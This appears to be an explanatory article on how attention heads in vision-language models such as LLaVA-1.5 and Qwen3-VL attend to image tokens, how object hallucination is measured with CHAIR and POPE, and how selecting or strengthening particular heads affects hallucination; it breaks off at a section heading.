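# Attention heads that read the image in vision-language models, and changing them to reduce object hallucination

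## How a vision-language model reads an image and how object hallucination is counted

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image along with a text prompt and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs and answer questions about them. The answers sometimes name things that are not in the picture, such as a bench in a photograph that has none. Researchers call this error object hallucination. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced the measure that most later work still uses, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. They also pointed out that many visually impaired readers of automatic captions would rather have a correct caption than a complete one.

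More recently, researchers have looked for the source of the error in the model's attention heads. A head is a small unit that copies information from some positions in the input to others, and a model with seven billion parameters has about a thousand of them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that some heads, which they named hallucination heads, raise the probability of false object words more than that of correct ones. If they are right, monitoring a few heads could catch such errors, and changing only those heads could reduce them. Whether they are right depends on what a head computes and how researchers count hallucinations.

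### From picture to text

Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, a model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled from three parts in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The first is the vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, which had already been trained to match pictures with their captions. It takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, so it returns 576 feature vectors, as *Imp* (2024) describes. The second is a projector, here a two-layer neural network, which converts each feature vector to the size of a word embedding, the vector that stands for a piece of text inside a language model. The 576 converted vectors are the image tokens. The third is the language model, Vicuna, which writes the answer.

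The image tokens go in front of the user's instruction, and the language model processes the two as one sequence. *SVIT* (2023) gives the whole path in one line, which in words is:

answer = language model([projector(encoder(image)), instruction])

The model uses this sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, selects the token with the highest score as the next token of the answer. The program appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

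When the model generates the sixtieth token of a caption, it uses 576 image tokens, the instruction and the 59 caption tokens it has already written. An object word can come from the image or from the preceding text, because Vicuna learned to continue text before it was connected to an image encoder. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a caption about a plate of broccoli that ends with a fork that wasn't in the picture. A model that had only the preceding words ranked "fork" as a likely continuation, whereas a model that had only the image did not. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found the same tendency on a larger scale. In four early vision-language models, roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects.

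### What one attention head computes

Inside the language model, every position in the sequence carries a vector. Each layer adds something to that vector and passes it on, and the running total is known as the residual stream. Leaving out normalization steps, Yang and colleagues write the work of one layer as two additions, where Z holds the vectors of all positions:

Ẑ = Z + MHA(Z)

Z_next = Ẑ + MLP(Ẑ)

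MHA is multi-head attention, the only step at which information moves between positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 heads in all, and each head computes

head(Z) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The matrices Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three different linear transformations of Z, and each head learns its own version of them. When the model is about to write the next word, the head takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one. It divides these numbers by √d, where d is the length of a key vector (128 in this model), and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors. Because later positions are excluded, the vectors at the image positions don't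 depend on the user's question, which comes after the image. The question can only affect how the text positions use those vectors.

In the formula, the weights, softmax(QKᵀ/√d), show how much the head attends to each position, and the weighted sum of value vectors is its output. A position can have a large weight and still contribute little to the output. For example, suppose a head puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three positions whose value vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 5). Its output is (0.3, 0.5). Most of this comes from the third position, which has only 10 percent of the weight, while the first position has 60 percent and contributes nothing because its value vector is zero.

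The usual measure of a head's image attention uses only its attention weights. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) divides the head's total weight on image tokens by its total weight on all tokens. The paper uses this share as a warning signal and states that it does not prove that a word is based on the image. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) points to attention sinks in real models, which are tokens that draw a great deal of weight without necessarily supplying useful visual evidence. A head can therefore have high image attention and still pass little information about the picture to the rest of the model.

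The layer joins the outputs of its 32 heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix before adding it to the residual stream. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's 128 numbers by their own slice of the matrix and summing the results, so each head adds a separate vector to the stream. This makes experiments on single heads possible. A researcher can set one head's output to zero without directly changing the other 1,023, although heads in later layers will then receive a different input. A researcher can also edit the weights, which changes the source of the information and not just its amount.

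### Counting false objects

The standard measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach and colleagues defined two versions:

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR_I = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" gives the example of the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", written for a photograph with no bench. One of the three objects it names is not in the photograph, so CHAIR_I is 1/3, and CHAIR_S is 1 because the caption contains an error. A second model described the same photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone", which scores 0 on both. For the two captions together, CHAIR_S is 1/2, or 50 percent, and CHAIR_I is 1/5, or 20 percent, because one of the five object mentions is false.

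To count hallucinated objects, a program splits the caption into words, makes them singular and uses a list of synonyms to map them to 80 COCO object classes, so that "player" counts as a person. Special rules handle compounds, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. To determine which objects are in the image, the program combines the labels that annotators gave it with the objects that people mentioned in their reference captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone caused some real objects to be counted as hallucinated, because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, for example, and people writing captions leave out much of what is in a scene.

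CHAIR checks only 80 object classes, so it doesn't count an invented guitar as a hallucination. *OVFact* (2025) notes that a model can improve its score by naming no objects or only objects outside those classes, and repeating correct objects can also lower CHAIR_I. CHAIR can also count correctly named objects as hallucinations. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) shows a caption that correctly mentions a stove and a bottle, but both count as hallucinations because the annotation lists only an orange and a person. The matching also ignores context. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, removed "orange" from their main analysis because captions so often used it for the color. CHAIR doesn't record wrong colors, counts or spatial relations.

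In POPE, the other common test, Li and colleagues ask the model "Is there a … in the image?" instead of having it write a caption. They ask about both present and absent objects, and choose the absent ones at random, by overall frequency, or (in the "adversarial" split) because they often appear alongside objects in the picture. The scores depend on which tokens are taken to mean "yes" and "no". Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's adversarial F1 score from 76.1 to 82.2 without changing the model or its answers. The lower figure came from comparing the scores of two tokens for "yes" and "no" that the model never produced in 9,000 questions. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the images and found that 9.3 percent of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8 percent ambiguous, compared with 1.7 and 4.3 percent of the "no" labels.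 After correction, the model with the best average F1 dropped to tenth. Since POPE takes its labels from COCO, some of the same mistakes presumably affect CHAIR.

### Caption length

Length is the largest source of distortion when counting hallucinations in captions. When Li and colleagues prompted the original LLaVA with "Generate a short caption of the image", its CHAIR_S was 32.7 percent and its captions averaged 64.3 words. With "Provide a brief description of the given image", which means nearly the same thing, CHAIR_S rose to 62.7 percent and the average length to 90.7 words.

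Part of this is arithmetic. If each object mention had an independent 10 percent chance of being false, a caption with three mentions would contain an error 27 percent of the time and a caption with eight mentions 57 percent of the time, with no change in the model's accuracy per object. CHAIR_I would stay at 10 percent. In practice it rises too. Sandhu and colleagues captioned the same 400 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B under three limits on new tokens:

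| Token limit | Average words | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0 | 10.7 |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3 | 17.9 |

So the objects a longer caption adds are also less reliable than those near its beginning. Any method that shortens captions will lower both scores, even if it doesn't make the model better at using the image.

CHAIR_S also rises with the token limit in newer models. *Revis* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's score rises from 17.0 percent at a limit of 128 tokens to 45.0 percent at 512. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it rises from 9.0 percent at 64 tokens to 22.0 percent at 128 and 52.0 percent at 512.

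### Older and newer models under one protocol

A fair comparison between models has to hold the prompt, the images and the token limit fixed. Zohrabi and colleagues did this with 500 COCO images, the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." and a limit of 512 tokens, using versions with seven or eight billion parameters where these existed. Their F1 score combines precision (how many of the named objects are real) with recall (how many of the real objects the caption names). With greedy decoding and no attempt at mitigation, they obtained:

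| Model | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 | 15.2 | 75.1 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 15.9 | 72.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6 | 9.8 | 69.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6 | 8.7 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8 | 8.0 | 74.6 |

Half of LLaVA-1.5's detailed captions contain a false object, compared with a quarter of Qwen3-VL's. This is real progress, but F1 (last column) hardly differs between LLaVA-1.5 and the two newest models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. Because the newest models' share of false mentions is little more than half of LLaVA-1.5's, the similar F1 suggests that they also name somewhat fewer of the annotated objects. MiniGPT-4, from 2023, has a slightly lower CHAIR_S than InternVL3.5 but the lowest F1 of the five models.

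These figures cannot be compared with those in other papers, so a reported reduction in hallucination is meaningful only against a baseline from the same experiment. Qwen3-VL scores 24.8 percent here and 45.0 percent in *Revis*, although both use the same request for a detailed description and the same 512-token limit. *Revis* used only 100 images, which implies a standard error of about five points, too small to explain a 20-point gap. Something else must differ, perhaps the model variant, the length of the captions or the scoring code.

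### Why the research needs open weights

Chen and colleagues distinguish black-box methods, which use only a model's text or output scores, from white-box methods, which use its internal vectors or attention weights. All work on heads is white-box. A company that offers a model through a web interface returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but it does not share the attention weights of 1,024 heads or let outsiders set a head to zero or retrain it.

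Researchers still use LLaVA-1.5, even though newer models hallucinate less, partly because Liu and colleagues trained it entirely on public data and from a public language model, Vicuna. Yang and colleagues could therefore repeat the training on image instructions and compare LLaVA's heads with the same heads in Vicuna, which had not yet been trained on images. Outside researchers can measure how often a closed model names absent objects, but they cannot trace the errors to particular heads.

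## Measuring how attention to the image falls as the text grows

As a vision-language model writes, the text it can attend to gets longer, the number of image tokens stays the same, and the share of attention that goes to the image usually falls. *ReGround* (2026) lists several earlier reports of this. One of them, M3ID, measured how much the generated words depended on the image and found that this dependence also weakened as the answer grew. Because models name objects less reliably late in a caption than early on, many methods for reducing hallucination assume that falling attention causes the errors.

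### Defining image attention

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, write the image attention of head h in layer i at step t as

S_t(i, h) = sum of A_t(i, h, j) over all image tokens j

Averaging over all I layers, with H heads in each, gives one number per generated token:

S_t = (1 / (I × H)) × sum of S_t(i, h) over all layers and heads

Papers that report "image attention" often compute something slightly different, and the differences can be large.

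Studies differ in which layers they measure. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) reports that attention to the image drops considerably from the early layers to the late ones in LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2. *Remember-R1* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last layer, whereas *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses four middle layers. Averaging over heads can also hide a few that attend strongly to the image, so *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) also reports the maximum over all layers and heads.

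The measured share of attention on the image also depends on which tokens the denominator includes. *RAVE* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B concentrate attention on some prompt tokens in a way that resembles attention sinks. Suppose a head puts 60 percent of its attention on the system prompt, 20 percent on the image and 20 percent on the rest of the text. Its image share is 20 percent if system tokens are counted and 50 percent if they aren't.

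Finally, a paper can report raw or normalized values. Yang, Cui and colleagues divide each model's curve by its starting value, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.20 looks the same as one from 0.04 to 0.02. Chen, Tang and colleagues subtract the late average from the early average, so the fall from 0.40 is ten times as large as the fall from 0.04.

### How far it falls

Yang, Cui and colleagues had eight open models caption 500 COCO images, using greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. Most of the models had seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers divided each caption into 20 equal parts and compared attention to the image in the first and last parts. It fell by 53 percent in InternVL3, by 80 percent in LLaVA-OneVision, and by amounts between these in five other models. In InstructBLIP, which compresses each image into just 32 tokens before passing it to the language model, it fell by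 only 26 percent.

Yang, Cui and colleagues found that image attention fell between the first and last fifths of the generated tokens in 91.1 to 99.5 percent of heads, depending on the model. At the lower figure, a model with 1,024 heads, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, would have only about 90 heads in which it did not fall.

The captions differ in length, so these percentages can't be compared directly across models. LLaVA-OneVision wrote 214 words on average and InternVL3 only 105, so LLaVA-OneVision had more text competing with the image for attention by the end. Length can't fully explain the differences, though, because Qwen3-VL wrote the longest captions (324 words) and did not have the largest drop.

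Models that reason at length before answering show a similar pattern, except that attention to the image rises before it falls. Sammani and Deligiannis measured eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on four sets of visual reasoning questions. Image attention peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined steadily, while attention to the model's own earlier text kept growing. The maximum over heads also declined, so no head kept attending to the image at the peak level. The curves plot attention by token position and include every position that at least 20 percent of the answers reached. The right-hand end of each curve therefore represents only the longer answers, which may belong to harder questions.

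### Dilution

Part of the decline comes from what researchers call dilution. A head's softmax weights always sum to one, so each new text token takes some weight from the tokens already there, even if the head's raw scores for the image tokens don't change.

Take 576 image tokens, as in LLaVA-1.5, and suppose that before normalization each has a weight of 1 and each text token a weight of 5. With n text tokens, the image share is

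576 / (576 + 5n)

| Text tokens | Image share |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 |

As the text grows from 50 to 500 tokens, the share falls by 73 percent, which is within the range that Yang, Cui and colleagues measured. In the lower rows, doubling the text nearly halves the share because the text already makes up most of the denominator.

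Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, turned this into a general bound. They assume that the image tokens' total weight before normalization never exceeds a constant β, and that the text tokens' weight averages at least μ per token. The image share after t text tokens then satisfies

image share ≤ β / (β + μt)

For large t, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In the worked example, β is 576, μ is 5 and the two sides are equal. In a real model, the query changes with every token, so the actual share can rise for a while without exceeding the bound, as it does in the early peak.

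Huang and colleagues tested the law on Qwen3-VL-8B by asking it to describe COCO pictures in extreme detail, as if to a painter who could not see them. They chose this task because it requires information from the image throughout. The image share approximately followed the 1/t trend. The ratio of text weight to image weight grew linearly at first, then levelled off at almost 100. The assumption about μ no longer holds there, because the total weight of the text has stopped growing with its length. The 1/t law describes the early and middle part of a long answer, after which the image share settles at around one percent.

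Yang, Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, but dilution alone doesn't explain several measurements. With the weights from the example, going from 20 to 120 text tokens would reduce the image share by 43 percent for a model with 576 image tokens and by 79 percent for one with 32. InstructBLIP, which has 32, should therefore have had an especially large drop, but it had the smallest. Perhaps its heads put a large, constant weight on other tokens, which would slow the relative decline.

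Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, separated dilution from changes in preference. They recorded four heads of Qwen3.5-4B that attend strongly to the relevant part of the picture, over 2,144 reasoning texts with a median length of about 3,300 tokens. Ignoring attention sinks, they write the image share as

image share = σ(Δ + log n_image − log n_text)

Here σ is the logistic function, the two n's are the numbers of image and text tokens, and Δ is the gap between the average scores of image tokens and text tokens, with the averages defined so that the equation holds exactly. If dilution were the only cause of the fall in attention to the image, Δ would stay constant. In the worked example, Δ is −log 5.

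The logarithm of the image share fell with a slope of −1.09 against log n_text. Wang and colleagues call this close to pure dilution, but the slope can't be steeper than −1 if Δ is constant, so the heads' preference for the image must have weakened too. They also measured Δ directly and found that it fell with a slope of −0.43. Part of this drop comes from the growing distance between the image and the current token, which affects scores through the model's position encoding. When they left out the parts of the query and key vectors that carry position, the slope was still −0.24. It was −0.15 over all 128 heads that they could measure this way, so the four heads that matter most for finding details lost their preference faster than the average head.

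Attention also shifts within the image. Dilution can't explain this, because added text reduces the weight of all image tokens by the same factor. In the same four heads, the share of image attention on the relevant region dropped from 0.53 in the first quarter of the reasoning to 0.40 in the last. *v1* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift when the reasoning model TVC-7B described a marked region of a photograph. In the model's middle and late layers, tokens inside the region at first received more attention than the average image token, but halfway through the description they received about 0.8 times the average.

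Attention to the image can rise again after it has fallen. Shi and colleagues compared the 100 tokens before and after a user asked the model to check the image again. In one middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, image attention rose 3.6-fold, although the text had become slightly longer. When the model itself wrote that it would check the image, attention in that layer only doubled.

### Whether the decline causes errors

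The evidence from captions linking hallucination to lower image attention is correlational. Yang, Cui and colleagues found that hallucinated objects appeared later than real ones in the same caption, by 4.8 to 21.8 percent of its length, and that attention to the image was 0.1 to 9.7 percent lower for them. This gap in attention is small compared with the drop of half or more over a caption, and much of it could be due to the hallucinated words appearing later.

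Results from reasoning tasks differ on whether a decline in visual attention is linked to wrong answers. Chen, Tang and colleagues report that last-layer image attention drops more in incorrect answers than in correct ones. Difficult questions could cause both the larger drop and the mistakes, because they could lead to longer reasoning and more errors. Wang and colleagues compared one correct and one incorrect attempt at each of 110 questions, which keeps difficulty constant. They measured the preference for the relevant image region over a background area of equal size, where 0.5 means no preference. This preference fell from 0.71 to 0.61 over the course of the reasoning in both correct and incorrect attempts.

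A more direct test is to take the image away. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) had the 72-billion-parameter model QVQ-72B-Preview solve problems from MathVista, a collection of visual mathematics questions. They first discarded the 30.9 percent that it could answer without the picture. Then they cut each solution at one of eight points, deleted the image and had the model finish from the text it had already written. Accuracy was 43.1 percent with the image present throughout and 40.9 percent when it was removed at the halfway point. Removing it early could lower accuracy by around 20 percent.

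Sun and colleagues interpret this as "visual forgetting", meaning that in the second half the model relies on its own text and makes little use of the picture. They describe the loss from removing the image at the k-th cut as proportional to e^(−k). If this were exact, a loss of 2.2 points at k = 4 would imply a loss of 120 points at k = 0, so the real decay must be slower.

A more favorable reading of the same result is that the model has already taken what it needs from the image. A person who has copied the lengths and angles from a diagram can finish the calculation without looking at it again. Wang and colleagues' measurements of attention heads fit this reading. The heads attended preferentially to the relevant region at tokens in the reasoning that stated a visual fact, but not at the token that gave the final answer, when the facts were already in the text.

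Sammani and Deligiannis favor this second reading. They deleted all image tokens after a fixed number of generated tokens and let the model continue. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Image removed after | WeMath | LogicVista | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 72.3 | 50.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| 50 tokens | 64.6 | 34.4 | 64.2 | 73.9 |
| 100 tokens | 69.9 | 42.9 | 66.3 | 73.6 |
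| 200 tokens | 71.7 | 49.1 | 68.0 | 73.9 |
| 300 tokens | 72.0 | 50.7 | 67.6 | 73.8 |

Removing the image early lowers accuracy considerably on mathematics (WeMath) and logic puzzles (LogicVista), but removing it after 200 tokens avoids most of that loss. Some of this improvement is an artifact, because answers that end before the cutoff are unaffected by the removal. Qwen3-VL-4B's answers on HallusionBench, for example, averaged only 109 tokens. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B depended on the image for longer. Its accuracy on LogicVista was 51.6 percent with the image, 46.0 percent when the image was removed after 200 tokens, and 47.5 percent when it was removed after 300.

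The two experiments also leave the model with different information. Sun and colleagues reset the stored vectors and fed the partial solution back in as plain text, so the model kept only what it had put into words. Sammani and Deligiannis kept the vectors the model had computed for earlier text while the image was still present. Those vectors can hold visual information that isn't in the text. *ReGround* cites work by Kaduri and colleagues in which the vectors of the question's tokens acted as a compressed description of the whole image.

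Relying on earlier text can cause errors when that text is wrong. Shi and colleagues tested this with 800 pairs of similar images that require different answers to the same question. After the model had reasoned about one image, they replaced it with the other and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again". Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image, but 34.1 percent after the swap. Accuracy fell as they kept more of the earlier reasoning. When the user asked the model to look again in a new turn, accuracy rose to 85.4 percent, even with all of the earlier reasoning kept.

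In ordinary use, a model that misreads an image early on is in a similar position to one whose image has been swapped, because its text contradicts the image. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) describes this case, in which the final answer may follow misleading reasoning while the image still supports a different answer.

Two attempts to restore the lost attention fit this distinction. Wang and colleagues raised the image scores of their four heads just enough to cancel dilution, and accuracy on 1,396 questions about small details went from 74.1 to 74.2 percent. Shi and colleagues doubled the weights on image tokens in every head after the swap, when the text was wrong by design, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking improved from 36.6 to 54.8 percent, against 76.0 percent without a swap. The comparison is loose because one experiment changed four heads and the other changed all of them.

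Neither image-removal experiment involved captions. In a reasoning problem, the model may need only a few facts from the image and can write them down early. A detailed caption keeps introducing new objects, and the sentences already written rarely show whether the next object is in the image. A decline in attention to the image that does little harm in the second half of a geometry problem could therefore still matter in the last sentences of a caption.

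## Selecting heads by where they look in the image

Image attention measures how much of a head's weight falls on the image, but not where it falls within the image. For example, a head can put half of its weight on the image tokens and spread it evenly over sky, wall and floor. To find heads that respond to particular objects, researchers also have to examine how each head distributes its attention over the image.

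In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) selected heads by where they look in the image, for ten open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attention map over all heads was sparse and noisy, but a few individual heads consistently attended to the object that the text referred to across images. Kang and colleagues call these localization heads. They found these heads using pairs of images and phrases, without any information about where the objects were.

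### The selection procedure

The pairs come from RefCOCO, a collection of COCO photographs with short phrases that each refer to one object, such as "third from right" for a banana in a row. For every pair, the researchers record each head's attention weights from the last text token to the image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gives 576 weights per head, one for each image token. The researchers use the last text token because it can draw on all the words before it, so they treat its query vector as representing the whole phrase.

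The head's image attention at that position is the total of these weights, which Kang and colleagues call the attention sum. They average it over 1,000 random pairs from RefCOCO's training set and sort the heads by the result. Most heads have low values, and the curve bends upward towards the end. They set the threshold where the curve bends most sharply, 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and keep only the heads that reach it. They also leave out the first two layers, which are known to work differently from the rest.

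For each remaining head, they arrange the 576 weights in the image's 24 by 24 grid. Cells above the average weight become 1 and all others become 0. Cells with the value 1 that touch, even at a corner, form a connected component. The spatial entropy of the map is

H = −(sum of P(C) × log P(C) over all components C)

where P(C) is the number of cells in component C divided by the number of cells in all components together. Take a map with two components, one of 9 cells and one of 1 cell. With natural logarithms, its entropy is

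H = −0.9 × log 0.9 − 0.1 × log 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33

A map with five equal components has an entropy of log 5, or 1.61. The first map has a lower entropy because nearly all of its marked cells are in one place. Kang and colleagues say the measure ranges from 0 to 1, but by their formula the entropy of any map with three or more equal components exceeds 1. This doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the order of the heads.

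For each of the 1,000 pairs, the researchers select the ten heads with the lowest entropy. A head's selection frequency is the share of pairs in which it is selected, and the heads with the highest frequency are the localization heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 ranks first and head 13 of the same layer ranks second. The top three heads stayed the same when the researchers tried other plausible thresholds or selected anywhere from 1 to 14 heads per pair.

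The procedure needs each image token to correspond to a fixed place in the image grid. Kang and colleagues consider it less suitable for models that pool the image into a few tokens, because pooling removes this correspondence.

### What three heads can locate

Spatial entropy depends only on the sizes of the components, so a single compact patch has an entropy of zero whether it covers the right object, the wrong object or an empty corner. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each head's binarized map with the true outline of the object, which the selection had not used. They measured overlap as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Among heads selected in at least 1 percent of pairs, the rank correlation between selection frequency and average overlap was above 0.7 in every model. *Self-Improving Small Object Grounding in LVLMs* (2026) separately supports the entropy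 criterion. In the layers that mattered most for locating objects, attention was more concentrated when the predicted box was accurate.

The researchers then used the heads to draw boxes. They smoothed the maps of the top three heads, added them together, binarized the sum and put a box around the largest region. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box reaches 0.5. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on the validation sets of RefCOCO and two related collections:

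| System | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Shikra-7B, fine-tuned to give boxes | 87.0 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| Ferret-7B, fine-tuned to give boxes | 87.5 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| CogVLM-17B, fine-tuned to give boxes | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| GroundVLP, earlier training-free method | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |

Using only three of the model's 1,024 heads, the method comes within two points of Shikra and Ferret, which use the same base language model as LLaVA-1.5 and had extra training for this task. The larger CogVLM still scores clearly higher. The method adds no training, but Kang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA and similar models may have learned to locate objects from box coordinates in their original training data.

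Choosing heads by attention sum and entropy together works much better than using either alone. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads chosen by both criteria gave 87.2 percent correct boxes on RefCOCO, compared with 23.9 percent for attention sum alone and 31.3 percent for entropy alone. Choosing the three best heads separately for each image gave only 67.4 percent, because a head's attention can form a compact patch in a single image by accident. When a separate segmentation model used the boxes to outline objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 70.3 with one head to 74.2 with three, then fell to 65.4 with five.

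Heads can be ranked more simply where true boxes are available. Wang and colleagues ranked the 128 heads they studied in Qwen3.5-4B by how strongly each attended to the box containing the evidence for the answer. They repeated the ranking on a different set of questions, about small objects in high-resolution photographs. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.80 and shared six of their top eight heads.

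### What locating an object leaves open about hallucination

These results show that LLaVA-1.5's attention weights often contain the position of a named object, but not that its answers use this information. When Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to write the box coordinates itself, it got 2.92 percent right on RefCOCOg, compared with 82.3 percent for boxes derived from the attention of its three heads. Part of this gap may come from the difficulty of writing exact coordinates as text, but the model can still attend to the right place and give the wrong answer.

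Every phrase in RefCOCO refers to something in the picture, but a hallucinated object has no correct location. A head must still assign its attention weights somewhere when the phrase names an absent object, and the procedure doesn't test whether the resulting map looks different. Kang and colleagues also measured attention after the model had received the complete phrase, whereas in a caption, a head can influence an object word only before the model has written it.

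Finding an object is also a different task from recognizing it, and *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA and InternVL use largely distinct sets of heads for the two. Removing the heads important for classification also harmed localization, which suggests that the models identify an object first and then determine its extent. If so, a hallucination could begin in heads that selecting for compact attention maps would miss.

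### Excluding image tokens that attract attention

Many methods skip the entropy step and take the heads with the most image attention, which gives a different set. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) compared the two rankings in Qwen3-VL-8B while searching for heads whose attention moves to whichever region the question is about. The ten heads with the most image attention relative to their layer included none of the top ten localization heads. The two top-100 lists shared 33 heads, compared with about nine expected by chance. Gandikota and Bau used comic strips to select the heads, so the overlap could be different on photographs.

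Raw attention is misleading partly because some image tokens are attention sinks, which can also make the entropy criterion misleading. Suppose one sink takes half of a head's image attention and the other 575 tokens share the rest evenly. Only the sink gets above-average attention, so the map has one component and an entropy of zero, the best possible value. Kang and colleagues' published code has a partial safeguard for LLaVA, which, according to Gandikota and Bau, drops heads that concentrate on the bottom row of the image. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) raises the same objection to judging heads by the amount and concentration of their attention. Its method checks whether the attention changes with the question.

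Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, identify such tokens by a different sign. They use the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and reads off the most probable word. For an image token on a phone, the word is meaningless in the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B but becomes "phone" after layer 20. Some background tokens instead give the same irrelevant word, such as "kwiet", in layer after layer while attracting a great deal of attention. Chen, Li and colleagues call these inert tokens and find them as follows:

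1. They have the model caption 500 COCO images and record, for every image token, the sequence of words that the logit lens gives across the layers. The most frequent word in the sequence is the token's anchor.
2. They give each token a score, which is the product of the anchor's share of the sequence, how common that anchor is among all image tokens, and the attention that the token receives in the first ten steps of the caption. The last two factors are on a logarithmic scale.
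3. They average the scores for each anchor word. Words with unusually high averages become "hijacking anchors".
4. They calculate the share of each token's sequence that consists of hijacking anchors. Among the most attended tokens, this share is either clearly low or clearly high, and an automatic threshold separates the two groups. The tokens above it are inert.

Only about 1 percent of image tokens are inert, but about 75 percent of those are among the 5 percent that receive the most attention. Masking them hardly changed the F1 score on a part of POPE, so the model seems to need little of what they contain. The method can miss distractions, as in one example where an irrelevant image token drew a large share of attention without showing the repeated word.

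The Non-Hijacked Visual Attention Ratio (NHAR) is the share of a head's attention that goes to image tokens other than the inert ones. A head that puts 45 percent of its attention on inert image tokens and 15 percent on other image tokens has an NHAR of 0.15. A head that puts 2 percent on inert image tokens and 28 percent on the others has an NHAR of 0.28. The second head ranks higher by NHAR, even though the first puts twice as much total attention on the image. Chen, Li and colleagues average the score over correctly named objects and keep the top 450 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is 44 percent of all its heads and a far broader selection than three localization heads.

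The evidence that this ranking differs usefully from raw attention is indirect. The researchers strengthened the image attention of the heads that each ranking selected in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and measured hallucination in captions:

| Heads strengthened | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 14.2 | 76.4 |
| Most image attention | 7.8 | 4.4 | 65.8 |
| Highest NHAR | 18.2 | 3.8 | 76.7 |

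Strengthening the heads with the most image attention gives the lowest CHAIR_S, but F1 falls by more than ten points. Since only 4.4 percent of the object mentions are false, the fall must come from captions that leave out many real objects. Strengthening the NHAR heads avoids that loss. The two sets of heads therefore differ enough to affect the captions, although the table doesn't show how many heads they share. Chen, Li and colleagues chose the number of heads and the strength of the change to suit NHAR, and a weaker change to the other set might have lowered F1 less.

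### Scoring heads by what they contribute to the answer

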